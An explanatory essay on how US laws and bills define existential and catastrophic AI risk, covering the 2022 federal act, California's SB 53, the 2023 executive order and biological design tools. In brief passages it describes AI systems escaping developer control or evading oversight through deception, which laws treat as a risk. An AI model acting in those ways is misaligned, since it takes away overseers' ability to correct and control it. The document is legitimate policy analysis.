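# Should AI law name existential risk? How statutes and bills define catastrophic harm from AI

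## What it means for a law to name existential risk

Existential risk is the possibility of an outcome that ends humanity or permanently destroys its future. The term comes from philosophy. Since 2023 it has also been used in arguments about how governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI), because some of the people who build the most capable AI systems have warned that such systems could one day cause human extinction. A legislature that shares this worry, even in part, can write "human extinction" into a statute. It can also specify a number of deaths, list the dangerous things an AI system might do or help someone do, or regulate particular uses of AI without mentioning the worst case. The choice determines who owes a duty and which events the law covers.

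### Three separate questions

Debates on this subject tend to conflate three questions: whether the law should address extreme risks from AI, whether it should name them, and how large a harm the name should cover.

Whether a law names existential risk is a separate question from whether its supporters believe in that risk and whether it places duties on AI developers. A legislator who believes that AI could kill everyone may still leave the word "extinction" out of a bill, reasoning that a duty to test models and guard them against theft reduces the danger just as well without it. Congress defined existential risk as human extinction in a 2022 law on emergency planning, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, but assigned the resulting work to government departments rather than to AI developers. Someone who dismisses the idea of extinction by AI could still vote for California's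 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53), which addresses "catastrophic risk". The threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or damage to property of over $1 billion, according to the copy of the act in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

### Extinction, collapse and lasting loss of control

Definitions of existential risk usually start from *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The paper sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating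 intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

The second half of that definition covers futures in which people go on living but can never develop further. Bostrom excluded a conventional world war, and even a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. AI came fourth on his list of ways to go extinct suddenly, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. His example was a superintelligence, a machine far beyond human intellect, that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device to solve it.

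Later definitions mostly kept both extinction and the lasting loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom's revised definition, in *Existential Risk*, covers "premature extinction" or the destruction of humanity's potential for "desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord referred to threats to humanity's long-term potential, and the United Nations' disaster-reduction office to extinction or an irreversible end to development. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a report by the research institute RAND for the US government, lists these definitions together. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, observes that in ordinary usage writers more often use the term to mean only human extinction.

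The wide definition is difficult for lawmakers because somebody must decide what humanity's potential is and which development is desirable. Bostrom's answer in 2002 included the growth of humankind into "posthumanity", a goal few legislatures would consider. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, argues more generally that abstract and ambiguous definitions often mask moral and empirical assumptions. The term "human extinction" avoids most of these problems, but not all. Willis and colleagues point out that some researchers treat humanity as extinct only when the population reaches zero, while others set the threshold at fewer than 5,000 survivors. They also note that people disagree about whether minds uploaded to computers would count as humanity.

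Civilisational collapse is distinct from extinction. Willis and colleagues use the term for a fairly rapid social and political breakdown, generally with mass death, economic decline and the disintegration of governments. Survivors might rebuild, or they might eventually die out, since a collapsed society could not deflect an asteroid and might still have dangerous pathogens or nuclear material left over. A collapse can therefore be a catastrophe in its own right or a stage on the way to extinction, and people may not know at the time which it is.

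Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Even if it killed no one, a permanent loss of control could be existential in Bostrom's sense, because humanity would no longer decide its own future. Under a definition confined to extinction, it would count only if it led to everyone's death. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and notes that the leading developers typically build their capability tests around the sudden kind, along with cyberattacks and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons.

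"Catastrophic risk" is the broader term, and its threshold varies widely. A paper submitted to the UN disaster-reduction office, which Willis and colleagues discuss, defines a global catastrophe as one causing more than 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 meets that definition. Cancer, which kills about 10 million people a year, roughly meets it too, which suggests that the definition is implicitly about new events. Chin sets the threshold at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. The UN paper's death threshold is 200,000 times California's threshold of 50 casualties, which also counts serious injuries. Two people can therefore agree that the law should cover "catastrophic AI risk" when one means a bad industrial accident and the other means the worst pandemic in a century.

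The word "risk" also means different things in philosophy and law. For Bostrom, a risk exists whenever our best current judgement gives the bad outcome some probability. He counted the first atomic test as an existential risk because some people at the time feared it might ignite the atmosphere, although we now know it could not have. California's definition covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk. A developer could accept that its model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing disaster, which Bostrom would call a risk, and still argue that the chance is not material.

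### How the question reached legislatures

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "[m]itigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. More than 350 people signed in total, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023).

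The statement names extinction as an outcome but doesn't explain how it would happen or propose a rule. Its brevity probably helped people who otherwise disagreed to sign it, but it left legislators with little to copy into a bill beyond the word "extinction".

Five months later, governments chose the word "catastrophic" instead. At a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. The declaration does not define "catastrophic", and it never uses "extinction" or "existential". It singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent",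 alignment being the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it. It encourages developers to be open about their safety plans but does not oblige them to do anything. It also allows each country to classify risks according to its own circumstances and legal framework, which left the choice of words to national and regional lawmakers.

### Where in a statute the words stand

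A word can appear in several parts of a statute, and its effect depends heavily on where it appears. The title identifies the law. Findings record why the legislature acted. Definitions fix the meaning of terms. The operative sections impose duties, and each duty has a trigger, the set of facts that brings it into force. Penalties set the consequences for breaching a duty.

A law's findings are the weakest place to name existential risk. Killion (2022) explains in *Understanding Federal Legislation*, a Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress and their staff, that findings generally have no legal effect of their own and cannot override the plain meaning of the operative text. Titles have much the same limit. The US House's drafting office, the Office of the Legislative Counsel, calls findings "generally unnecessary" in its *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026)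 and asks members who want them to send in a draft.

Findings have weak legal force, but judges consult them when a law's operative words are unclear. In 2002 the Supreme Court read "disability" narrowly in the Americans with Disabilities Act, partly because a finding in the act gave a number of disabled Americans that seemed too low for a broad reading. Congress amended the law in 2008 to undo the result. Findings can also matter in constitutional challenges. Killion notes that if a law restricts protected speech, a court may check whether the findings document the harm, because speculative harm is not enough. A finding about extinction would be hard to support in such a case, because there can be no record of AI having caused an extinction.

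Definitions are much stronger, since courts normally apply them even where they depart from everyday meaning. Killion gives the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law that defines a whistleblower as someone who reports a violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An employee who had reported suspected violations only to senior management sought the act's protection from retaliation. An appeals court agreed that the act covered the employee, but the Supreme Court reversed. An AI law might impose a duty only where a model poses an "existential risk", and define that as a risk of human extinction. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model could kill half the world's population, but not the rest, would not have that duty.

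The verb in a definition affects what the law covers. Under the conventions of the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, "means" closes a list and "includes" leaves it open. A definition under which catastrophic risk "means" A, B or C therefore excludes any other danger, including one that nobody had thought of when the bill passed.

But a definition has an effect only where an operative section uses the term, and a prohibition without enforcement may change very little. SB 53 has a similar structure to the one Killion describes, although state drafting practice can differ from the federal rules. "Loss of control" first appears in a finding, as one of the dangers that advanced AI might pose. Deleting it there would change no company's obligations. The definition of catastrophic risk also lists, as one of the causes, a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Under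 the duties that use this definition, a large developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. Removing the words from the definition would narrow those duties, which are enforced through civil penalties.

The act also uses "loss of control" in a separate reporting duty, where the 50-casualty threshold does not apply. A developer must report any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury to even one person, normally within 15 days of discovering it.

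### The ways of naming

Legislators have roughly five ways to describe the danger they want a law to cover.

| Way of naming | What the text specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| By outcome | The final result | Existential risk as human extinction, in the U.S. Code |
| By harm threshold | A number of casualties or a sum of damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in SB 53 |
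| By listed cause | A way of doing harm | Expert-level help in creating a biological weapon, in SB 53 |
| By use category | An application, whatever the model's general capability | A rule for any AI system that runs an electricity grid |
| By type of system | A kind of model | A model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, in SB 53 |

Naming by type of system depends on defining a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. The Bletchley signatories defined the frontier by comparison, as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones of the day. That works in a declaration, but a company needs to know whether a law applies to it, preferably before it spends heavily on training. Legislators therefore often use a compute threshold, an amount of calculation above which duties apply, because a developer can estimate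 a model's compute in advance. AGORA's text of SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

The figure measures how much computing goes into training a model, which is only a proxy for how dangerous the model is. The California legislature acknowledged this in a finding that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. It also directed the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definition.

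A law can combine the five ways, and how it combines them matters as much as the wording of each. SB 53 joins three of them with an implicit "and": the harm must pass the threshold, arise from a listed cause, and involve a frontier model. If a frontier model gave expert help with a chemical weapon that injured 40 people and did little damage to property, the harm would fall short of the threshold. If a small model gave the same help and 400 people died, the harm would pass the threshold, but the definition would still exclude it because the model was not a frontier model.

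California's definition also requires the casualties or damage to arise from "a single incident", which suits an explosion or an outbreak but fits gradual loss of control poorly. Willis and colleagues describe a route to civilisational collapse in which AI spreads through critical infrastructure and harm accumulates slowly, with no single identifiable event. Such a process could end in the permanent loss that Bostrom had in mind without meeting California's definition.

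## A US statute that defines existential risk as human extinction

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which defines existential risk as human extinction, became US federal law on 23 December 2022, five months before the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction and AI. Congress passed the short disaster-planning measure as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023. The measure covers dangers of every kind, from asteroids to pandemics, and assigns the work to the Department of Homeland Security and its disaster agency, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

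### What Congress wrote and what it cut

The U.S. Code defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This is narrower than Bostrom's concept, but very broad in another respect, because it sets no minimum probability and has no equivalent of California's later "foreseeable and material" test.

The Act also defines a broader term, global catastrophic risk, as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" on a global scale. It doesn't specify a number of deaths or a dollar amount of damage. A word like "significantly" is workable for officials writing a report, but it would be much harder for a company to apply when trying to work out whether it had broken the law.

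The wording came from a U.S. Senate bill, the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). Rob Portman introduced it in June 2022 with fellow Republican John Cornyn and Democrats Gary Peters and Maggie Hassan. The Senate's homeland security committee rewrote the bill that December, and Congress changed it again before passing it.

| Provision | Senate committee's version | Act as passed |
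|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Potential for human extinction | The same |
| Global catastrophic risk | Events that could harm, set back or destroy civilisation | Events that could harm or set back civilisation |
| "Global catastrophic and existential threats" | Threats that can harm or destroy civilisation worldwide, or lead to human extinction | Threats that may destroy critical infrastructure or significantly harm civilisation |
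| Who leads | The President, with a new interagency committee | The Secretary of Homeland Security and FEMA's administrator |
| Plans to keep the government running | A separate report to Congress | No such report |
| Publication of the relief strategy | Required, with an optional restricted annex | Not required |

The oddest change is to the definition of "global catastrophic and existential threats", which, as enacted, no longer mentions extinction or requires the damage to be worldwide. Taken literally, it would cover an attack that destroyed the American power grid and harmed nobody abroad. The change probably has little effect, because the report the Act requires must cover existential risk anyway.

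Neither text mentions AI. Both give the same six examples of threats: nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt climate change, supervolcanoes, collisions with asteroids or comets, and "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". The last is broad enough to include AI, but it would also fit engineered viruses or nanotechnology. Congress let officials decide which technologies to study.

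### Duties for departments, none for developers

The work begins with an assessment, which the U.S. Code requires the Secretary and FEMA's administrator to coordinate with senior officials from across the government, including the President's national security adviser, the FBI, NASA, the Geological Survey and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Senate committee had also wanted to include the Director of National Intelligence and the chair of the Federal Reserve. The Act omits both, although the Secretary and the administrator may bring in anyone else they think appropriate.

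The Secretary must then report to the Senate committees on homeland security and armed services and the House committees on transportation and armed services. The first report was due within a year of the Act and another is due every ten years after that, which puts the second in 2033. That interval is very long for AI, though it is sensible for supervolcanoes.

The U.S. Code lists what each report must contain:

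- expert estimates of the total catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately
- analysis of the most worrying individual threats, with the uncertainties
- a comprehensive list of possible threats, even those of "very low likelihood"
- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years, and why
- an account of what limits the Secretary's ability to assess the risk

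The report must also recommend legislation, where appropriate, to support "the evaluation and assessment" of the risk, but it need not propose laws that would make extinction less likely. The Secretary may add other matters.

The Secretary must also add an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, which sets out how federal agencies work together in a disaster. The annex must contain a strategy for meeting the population's basic needs, such as food, water, shelter and health services, after a "catastrophic incident". The statute requires planners to assume that critical infrastructure has failed at several levels, that state and local governments are largely inoperable, and that the armed forces cannot help much. Within a year of adding the annex, FEMA must lead an exercise to test the strategy, and the Secretary must report the results to Congress within another year.

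The Act's planning requirement uses the term "catastrophic incident", which means a disaster that causes extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption "in an area". The requirement does not depend on the definition of existential risk, which makes sense because a relief plan is useful only if there are survivors. The word "extinction" therefore affects only what the department must study and report.

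The Act imposes no duties on private companies and has no penalties. It mentions businesses as partners in relief work. Under a rule of construction in the U.S. Code, the Secretary gains no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports. Even if the Secretary became convinced that a particular AI model could kill everyone, the Act would give the Secretary no power to make the developer test the model, guard it against theft or switch it off.

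### The 2024 assessment

The department and FEMA asked RAND for help with the assessment, through a research centre that RAND runs for the government. Willis and colleagues explain that the request focused on six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The last five come from the Act's examples. The Act does not name AI, but the executive branch substituted it for another of the Act's examples, "emerging technologies".

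For each hazard, the researchers estimated likelihood and consequences where they could, described what drives the risk, and judged whether it would change over the next decade. They also described the quality of the evidence, which varied enormously. Geological records suggest that a supereruption happens about once in 15,000 years, or a chance of roughly 0.2% over the Act's 30-year period. An asteroid about three kilometres across, big enough to cause global devastation, hits Earth about once in 10 million years, or a chance of three in a million over the same period. Nuclear war depends on human decisions, and published estimates of its probability this century range from negligible to more than 80%.

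The summary gives no figure for AI. Willis and colleagues call the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and dependent on human decisions about how to build and use the systems. They found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling of either likelihood or consequences. They thought global catastrophic risk as a whole was rising, but could not say with any confidence how much the risk from AI was rising.

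Their summary lists human extinction as a possible result of a large asteroid impact and of nuclear war. For AI, it instead lists greater risks of other catastrophes, such as nuclear war and pandemics; destabilised governments, economies and infrastructure; and potentially "human disempowerment". Disempowerment that left people alive would fall outside the Act's definition of existential risk, though it could still count as a global catastrophic risk.

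The assessment also shows that the Act behind it fits AI poorly. The Act requires planning for response and recovery after a catastrophe, but the assessment's entry for AI under that heading is "not applicable", because nobody knows enough about how such a catastrophe would unfold. Willis and colleagues also set out ways to reduce each risk. For AI these include building safe and trustworthy systems, pausing development until safety protocols exist, keeping humans in charge of high-risk decisions, monitoring systems after release and being able to roll them back. Developers or users of AI would have to carry out nearly all of these measures, and the Act provides no power to require them.

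Willis and colleagues recommended that governments develop plans for a risk once an assessment has adequate evidence behind it. That advice alone would place AI among the last risks to get a plan. They also recommended a federally funded research programme to reduce the uncertainty, and planning methods suited to uncertainty that research will not resolve. They add that their results do not necessarily reflect the department's official views.

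### Reading a missing word

In *Global Existential Risks*, the science policy writer Roger Pielke Jr. (2024) discussed the assessment and concluded that climate change is not an existential risk under the Act's definitions. He quoted the assessment's finding that the mechanisms of climate change can be devastating locally or regionally without necessarily amounting to a global catastrophe. He also quoted its discussion of mass mortality, which cited an earlier report that set the threshold for a catastrophic health risk at the death of a quarter of the population, about 2 billion people worldwide. The RAND researchers knew of no published study that suggested a single event on that scale. Pielke welcomed the assessment and worried that concern over the climate might draw attention away from risks that people watch less closely.

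His reading shows how people can use a narrow legal definition to dispute a label that others apply freely. His claim about extinction is well supported, but the assessment is a little less reassuring about catastrophe than he suggests. According to its summary, warming above 4°C has an under 1% chance of happening but could be catastrophic.

The summary does not list extinction for either AI or climate change, but the omission means more for climate change. Researchers have long observations of the climate and robust near-term temperature predictions, so the absence of a route to extinction is informative. They have little evidence of any kind about AI, so the summary may leave out extinction simply because so little is known.

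Pielke also wrote that Congress had asked for a focus on AI, but the Act contains no such request. This understandable mistake matters to anyone who cites the law as an example of Congress recognising AI as an extinction risk.

### The strategy and exercises since 2022

The report to Congress was due by 23 December 2023. Pielke wrote on 13 November 2024 that RAND's assessment had come out two weeks earlier, which would be about ten months after the deadline.

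There is less public evidence of the planning. One of the plans that the Act requires the Secretary to supplement is FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023), first issued in March 2023. It has five incident annexes, on food and agriculture, biological incidents, power outages, nuclear and radiological incidents, and oil and chemical spills. None covers catastrophic incidents in general. The Act was only three months old at the time, and FEMA reviews the plan every four years, so the gap proves little by itself. But no such annex, nor any exercise to test one, appears to have become public since.

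The Act's lack of a deadline for the strategy may have contributed. The bill that Portman introduced gave the President one year to produce it, but the committee's rewrite dropped that deadline. The exercise is due a year after the annex, and the report on it a year after the exercise, so neither comes due if the department never finishes the annex.

The lack of public information does not prove that nothing has happened. FEMA runs large national exercises under an older law, including one that simulates a major cyber incident. It does not publish the results, according to the website Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report. An exercise under the 2022 Act would belong to the same national programme and might be just as hard for the public to find out about.

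FEMA's future is in doubt. President Trump has suggested dissolving it in its current form, and some bills in Congress would abolish it while others would make it an independent cabinet-level agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026). A council he appointed to review FEMA published its final report in May 2026. Its recommendations include standards for catastrophic planning and exercises, as part of a shift towards state and local leadership, according to NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026). An executive order of March 2025 had already called for a review of national response policies and a move away from "all-hazards" planning, as NHMA's *Agency and White House Updates* describes. The 2022 Act relies on all-hazards planning, in which one plan serves for any kind of disaster.

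### Why the word passed

Supporters presented the bill as a matter of preparedness and defence. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* welcomed the backing of Portman and Peters, the senior Republican and Democrat on the homeland security committee, and described governments as "woefully unprepared". In Breaking Defense, Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, and Rogers, a former chair of the House intelligence committee, argued that the bill would help the Pentagon rank other existential threats relative to nuclear weapons. They called both the risk assessment and the review of plans for keeping the government running "critical steps", but Congress kept only the assessment.

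A statutory definition of existential risk as human extinction became law with sponsors from both parties. It surely helped that the law imposed no costs on companies and that no developer had a reason to lobby against a report by the Department of Homeland Security. In September 2026, by contrast, dozens of members of Congress were promoting proposals to regulate AI models, with little sign that any would pass, according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Some of these proposals use similar language in prohibitions, including a ban on AI able to "destroy or disempower humanity", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports.

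Cost is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Members voted on a vast defence bill, and few can have based their vote on a definition in its disaster-planning provisions. The Act also presented extinction alongside asteroids and supervolcanoes, threats in which no industry or political party has a stake, and it never mentioned AI. Its passage therefore does not show how Congress would have voted on the same words in a bill about AI, even one that required only a report.

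A drafter could not simply move the definition into a law that binds developers, because "potential" has no minimum probability. The law could cover almost any powerful model, or none, depending on whose judgement a court accepted. RAND's researchers could not say how likely an AI catastrophe was, even with a government commission and no opposing party to answer.

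## Biological design tools and the 2023 US executive order

On 30 October 2023, ten months after Congress defined existential risk as human extinction, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which placed duties on AI developers and identified dangerous models by what they could do. For models trained on biological data, reporting duties began at a thousandth of the usual amount of computing. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California later adopted the general threshold in SB 53, but not the biological one.

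### What a biological design tool does

A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design biological molecules or organisms. Smith, Rose and colleagues call these tools "narrow but highly capable" in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*. AlphaFold, the best known, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Other tools work in the opposite direction. A researcher specifies a function, such as binding to a particular virus, and the tool proposes sequences that might achieve it. Some tools predict how a virus will mutate, which could help vaccine designers prepare for new variants. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* warns that such predictions could also help someone engineer a virus that evades immunity.

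A chatbot learns mostly from text, and can explain a published method in plain language or help someone work out why an experiment failed. A biological design tool may produce only a string of letters standing for DNA or amino acids, so its user must already know how to choose the tool, judge the output, and make and test the molecule. Roughly speaking, a chatbot might help a novice do what experts can already do, while a design tool might help an expert do something new. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the examples of designing a new pathogen and of slightly altering a known sequence so that it becomes more dangerous but no longer matches a prohibited one.

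Size is a poor guide to what these tools can do. A general-purpose model must learn grammar, history and programming as well as biology, while a specialised model trains on one kind of data. The specialised model can therefore outperform a far larger chatbot at a particular biological task with much less training computation. This ability also has legitimate uses. Zakaria (2026) notes in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that these models could speed up drug and vaccine development by providing insights that once took years of experiments.

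### A definition based on capability

The order's central term was "dual-use foundation model". To qualify, a model had to be trained on broad data, contain at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It would generally use self-supervision, which means learning from raw data without human labels. It also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples of such dangers:

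- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons
- enabling powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in a wide range of targets
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

The definition mentions neither extinction nor a number of deaths, so a model might meet it whether it could help a terrorist kill a hundred people or a hundred million. This has a practical advantage because a developer can test whether a model gives useful advice on weapons, but not whether it will end humanity. The three examples follow the words "such as by", so they are not exhaustive. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from exploiting its dangerous capabilities.

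The definition's first example fits chatbots better than biological design tools, because it concerns help for non-experts. A tool that only a trained virologist could use would qualify only because the list of examples is not exhaustive. In a commentary on the order, CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, took the definition to refer to highly capable general-purpose models such as GPT-4.

Companies developing or intending to develop these models had to tell the government how they protected the training process and the finished model's weights (its learned parameters), and who held those weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Until official testing guidance appeared, the reports had to include the results of any tests of whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop biological weapons.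 The order did not ban or license any model.

### A model between the two thresholds

The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with more than 10^23 if its developer trained it "using primarily biological sequence data". The order does not explain the choice of 10^23.

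Suppose a company trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion letters of DNA, treating each letter as one unit of data. A common rule of thumb for this kind of model puts training at six operations per parameter for each unit of data:

6 × (10 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^23 operations

The computing used to train the model was 20% above the biological threshold and about 1/830 of the general one. The company would have had nothing to report if it had used the same amount of computing to train on English text. Training on half as much DNA would have put the model below both thresholds.

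But the example fits the order's own definition badly.

| Part of the definition | Large chatbot | The DNA model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on broad data | Yes | Doubtful |
| At least tens of billions of parameters | Usually | No, or only just |
| Applicable across a wide range of contexts | Yes | Doubtful |
| High performance at seriously risky tasks | Possibly | Possibly |

The reporting duties applied to "potential dual-use foundation models", so the company might have argued that it owed no report. The better reading is that the interim thresholds applied anyway, since the order covered "any model" above them and the biological rule would otherwise have applied to very few models. The drafters could have avoided this argument by defining biological models separately.

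The terms "primarily" and "sequence data" also narrowed the rule. A model trained on 40% DNA sequences and 60% scientific papers would not use "primarily" biological sequence data, so it would face only the higher threshold. A tool trained mainly on protein structures or chemical properties might not count as using "sequence data."

The most important limit may have been that the rule on models covered only companies, while the order's separate rule on large computing clusters covered "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities". A university or non-profit institute could probably have trained a biological model above the threshold without having to report it.

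### What followed the revocation

The revocation removed the basis for both reporting thresholds. The new administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for less regulation, and an executive order that December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos, a model able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities. The White House then briefly considered reviewing the most capable models before release, but in June it settled on a voluntary scheme in which companies may give the government early access. Executive Order 14409 deals mainly with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

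The government has meanwhile promoted the use of AI in biology. President Trump's Genesis Mission order directs the Department of Energy to build a research platform that could combine large biological datasets, powerful models and automated laboratories. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the order requires strong vetting of outside users and compliance with federal security standards. Those conditions apply only to the department's platform, so a company or university building a biological model elsewhere would not have to meet them.

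Federal policy on laboratory research changed more in July 2026, when the government prohibited federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defined by outcomes such as making an agent more transmissible or helping it evade detection. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* describes this as a move away from lists of pathogens. The policy can apply to any biological agent, provided the research could also have significant negative consequences for society. This is a useful precedent for defining a danger by its effects. But the policy covers research "involving a biological agent", which may not include designing a sequence on a computer.

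### How laws on frontier models miss them

Most US bills on frontier AI adopted the order's high general threshold, and some added a test based on revenue or the cost of computing. CSIS found that all the US bills it compared, including those from California, New York and Illinois, cover CBRN risks. A law can therefore name biological weapons as a danger but leave out models built specifically for biological design.

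SB 53, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained on broad data using more than 10^26 operations, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The DNA model in the example would miss the compute threshold and probably the other criteria too, so lowering the threshold alone would not be enough to cover it. The EU AI Act's systemic-risk category has a lower compute threshold, and regulators can designate models below it, but the category covers only general-purpose models.

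These laws do cover one route to the same harm, in which a frontier chatbot operates a biological design tool for a user. The chatbot's developer may have to consider that use in its risk assessment. The design tool's developer would still have no duty, and neither law would cover an expert who downloaded the tool and ran it directly.

### What the tools can do, and who can get them

In August 2026 *Science* published work from Stanford University and the non-profit Arc Institute in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses. The viruses infect bacteria and might lead to new treatments, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The work does not show that AI can help design a virus that spreads between people. Neither institution is a company, so the 2023 order would probably not have required a report even if the model had exceeded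 10^23 operations.

In a paper published in *Science* in October 2025, researchers used AI to redesign proteins and found that some of the new sequences evaded the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. They worked only on computers and did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared, which is encouraging, but that outcome depended on researchers finding the flaw before anyone exploited it.

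The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, described advances in biological tools as "steady, incremental" in its spring 2026 review. When OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, the system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of producing a benchmark protein from $698 to $422 a gram. The Hindustan Times reported that people still had to keep the laboratory running.

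Many of the riskier tools are freely available, and a new law cannot retrieve copies of a model that its developer has already released openly. In their Global Risk Index, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, judged that 23% of the highest-performing advanced biological tools had high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source. In a separate survey of 375 biological tools, only 3% had any safeguards.

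AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, may reduce the expertise needed to use these tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, reports that agents can already choose and operate several biological tools. It also warns that frontier systems may increasingly help users recreate a restricted tool or restore abilities that its developer removed.

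Evidence on novices is less alarming. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND examined transcripts from a 2025 experiment in which novices attempted laboratory work with chatbots, and found that the chatbots often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. However, AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, and newer chatbots may do better at helping novices. We can also learn little from the experiment about what a trained biologist could do with a specialised design tool.

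### The case for a separate category

The argument for naming biological design tools in law is that a general rule on frontier models misses some of the models that pose the danger it is meant to address. A separate category could impose a modest requirement that developers above a threshold report what they trained, what they tested and how they control access, with no new duties for other developers.

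A stricter version could follow NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which proposes tiering access by a tool's risk and checking that users are legitimate. FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026) instead treats "biological design workflows" as a high-risk use that needs tiered approval, independent review and audit logs. Regulating the use covers both general-purpose agents and specialised tools, but it is hard to enforce against someone who runs a downloaded model in private.

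Critics have a good point about research. The tools help people develop medicines, many come from academic laboratories, and open release lets other scientists check and improve them. Compliance that is routine for OpenAI could be a serious burden for a university team of five. That is a strong reason to exempt low-risk tools and keep reporting simple, but a weaker objection to having any category at all, since most leading tools would fall outside the highest-risk group by the Global Risk Index's figures.

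Compute is also a weak proxy for biological danger. Under the 2023 order, a company would have had to report a large model of wheat genomes, but not a small model trained on viruses that infect people. Training data would probably be a better trigger, and developers know what data they plan to use before training begins. The order commissioned a National Academies study of the risks of training generative models on biological data, especially data on pathogens. A data-based rule would need regular updating, and a determined developer could mislabel its data. Still, the weakness of the 10^23 threshold is a reason to find a better trigger rather than leave these models out of the law.

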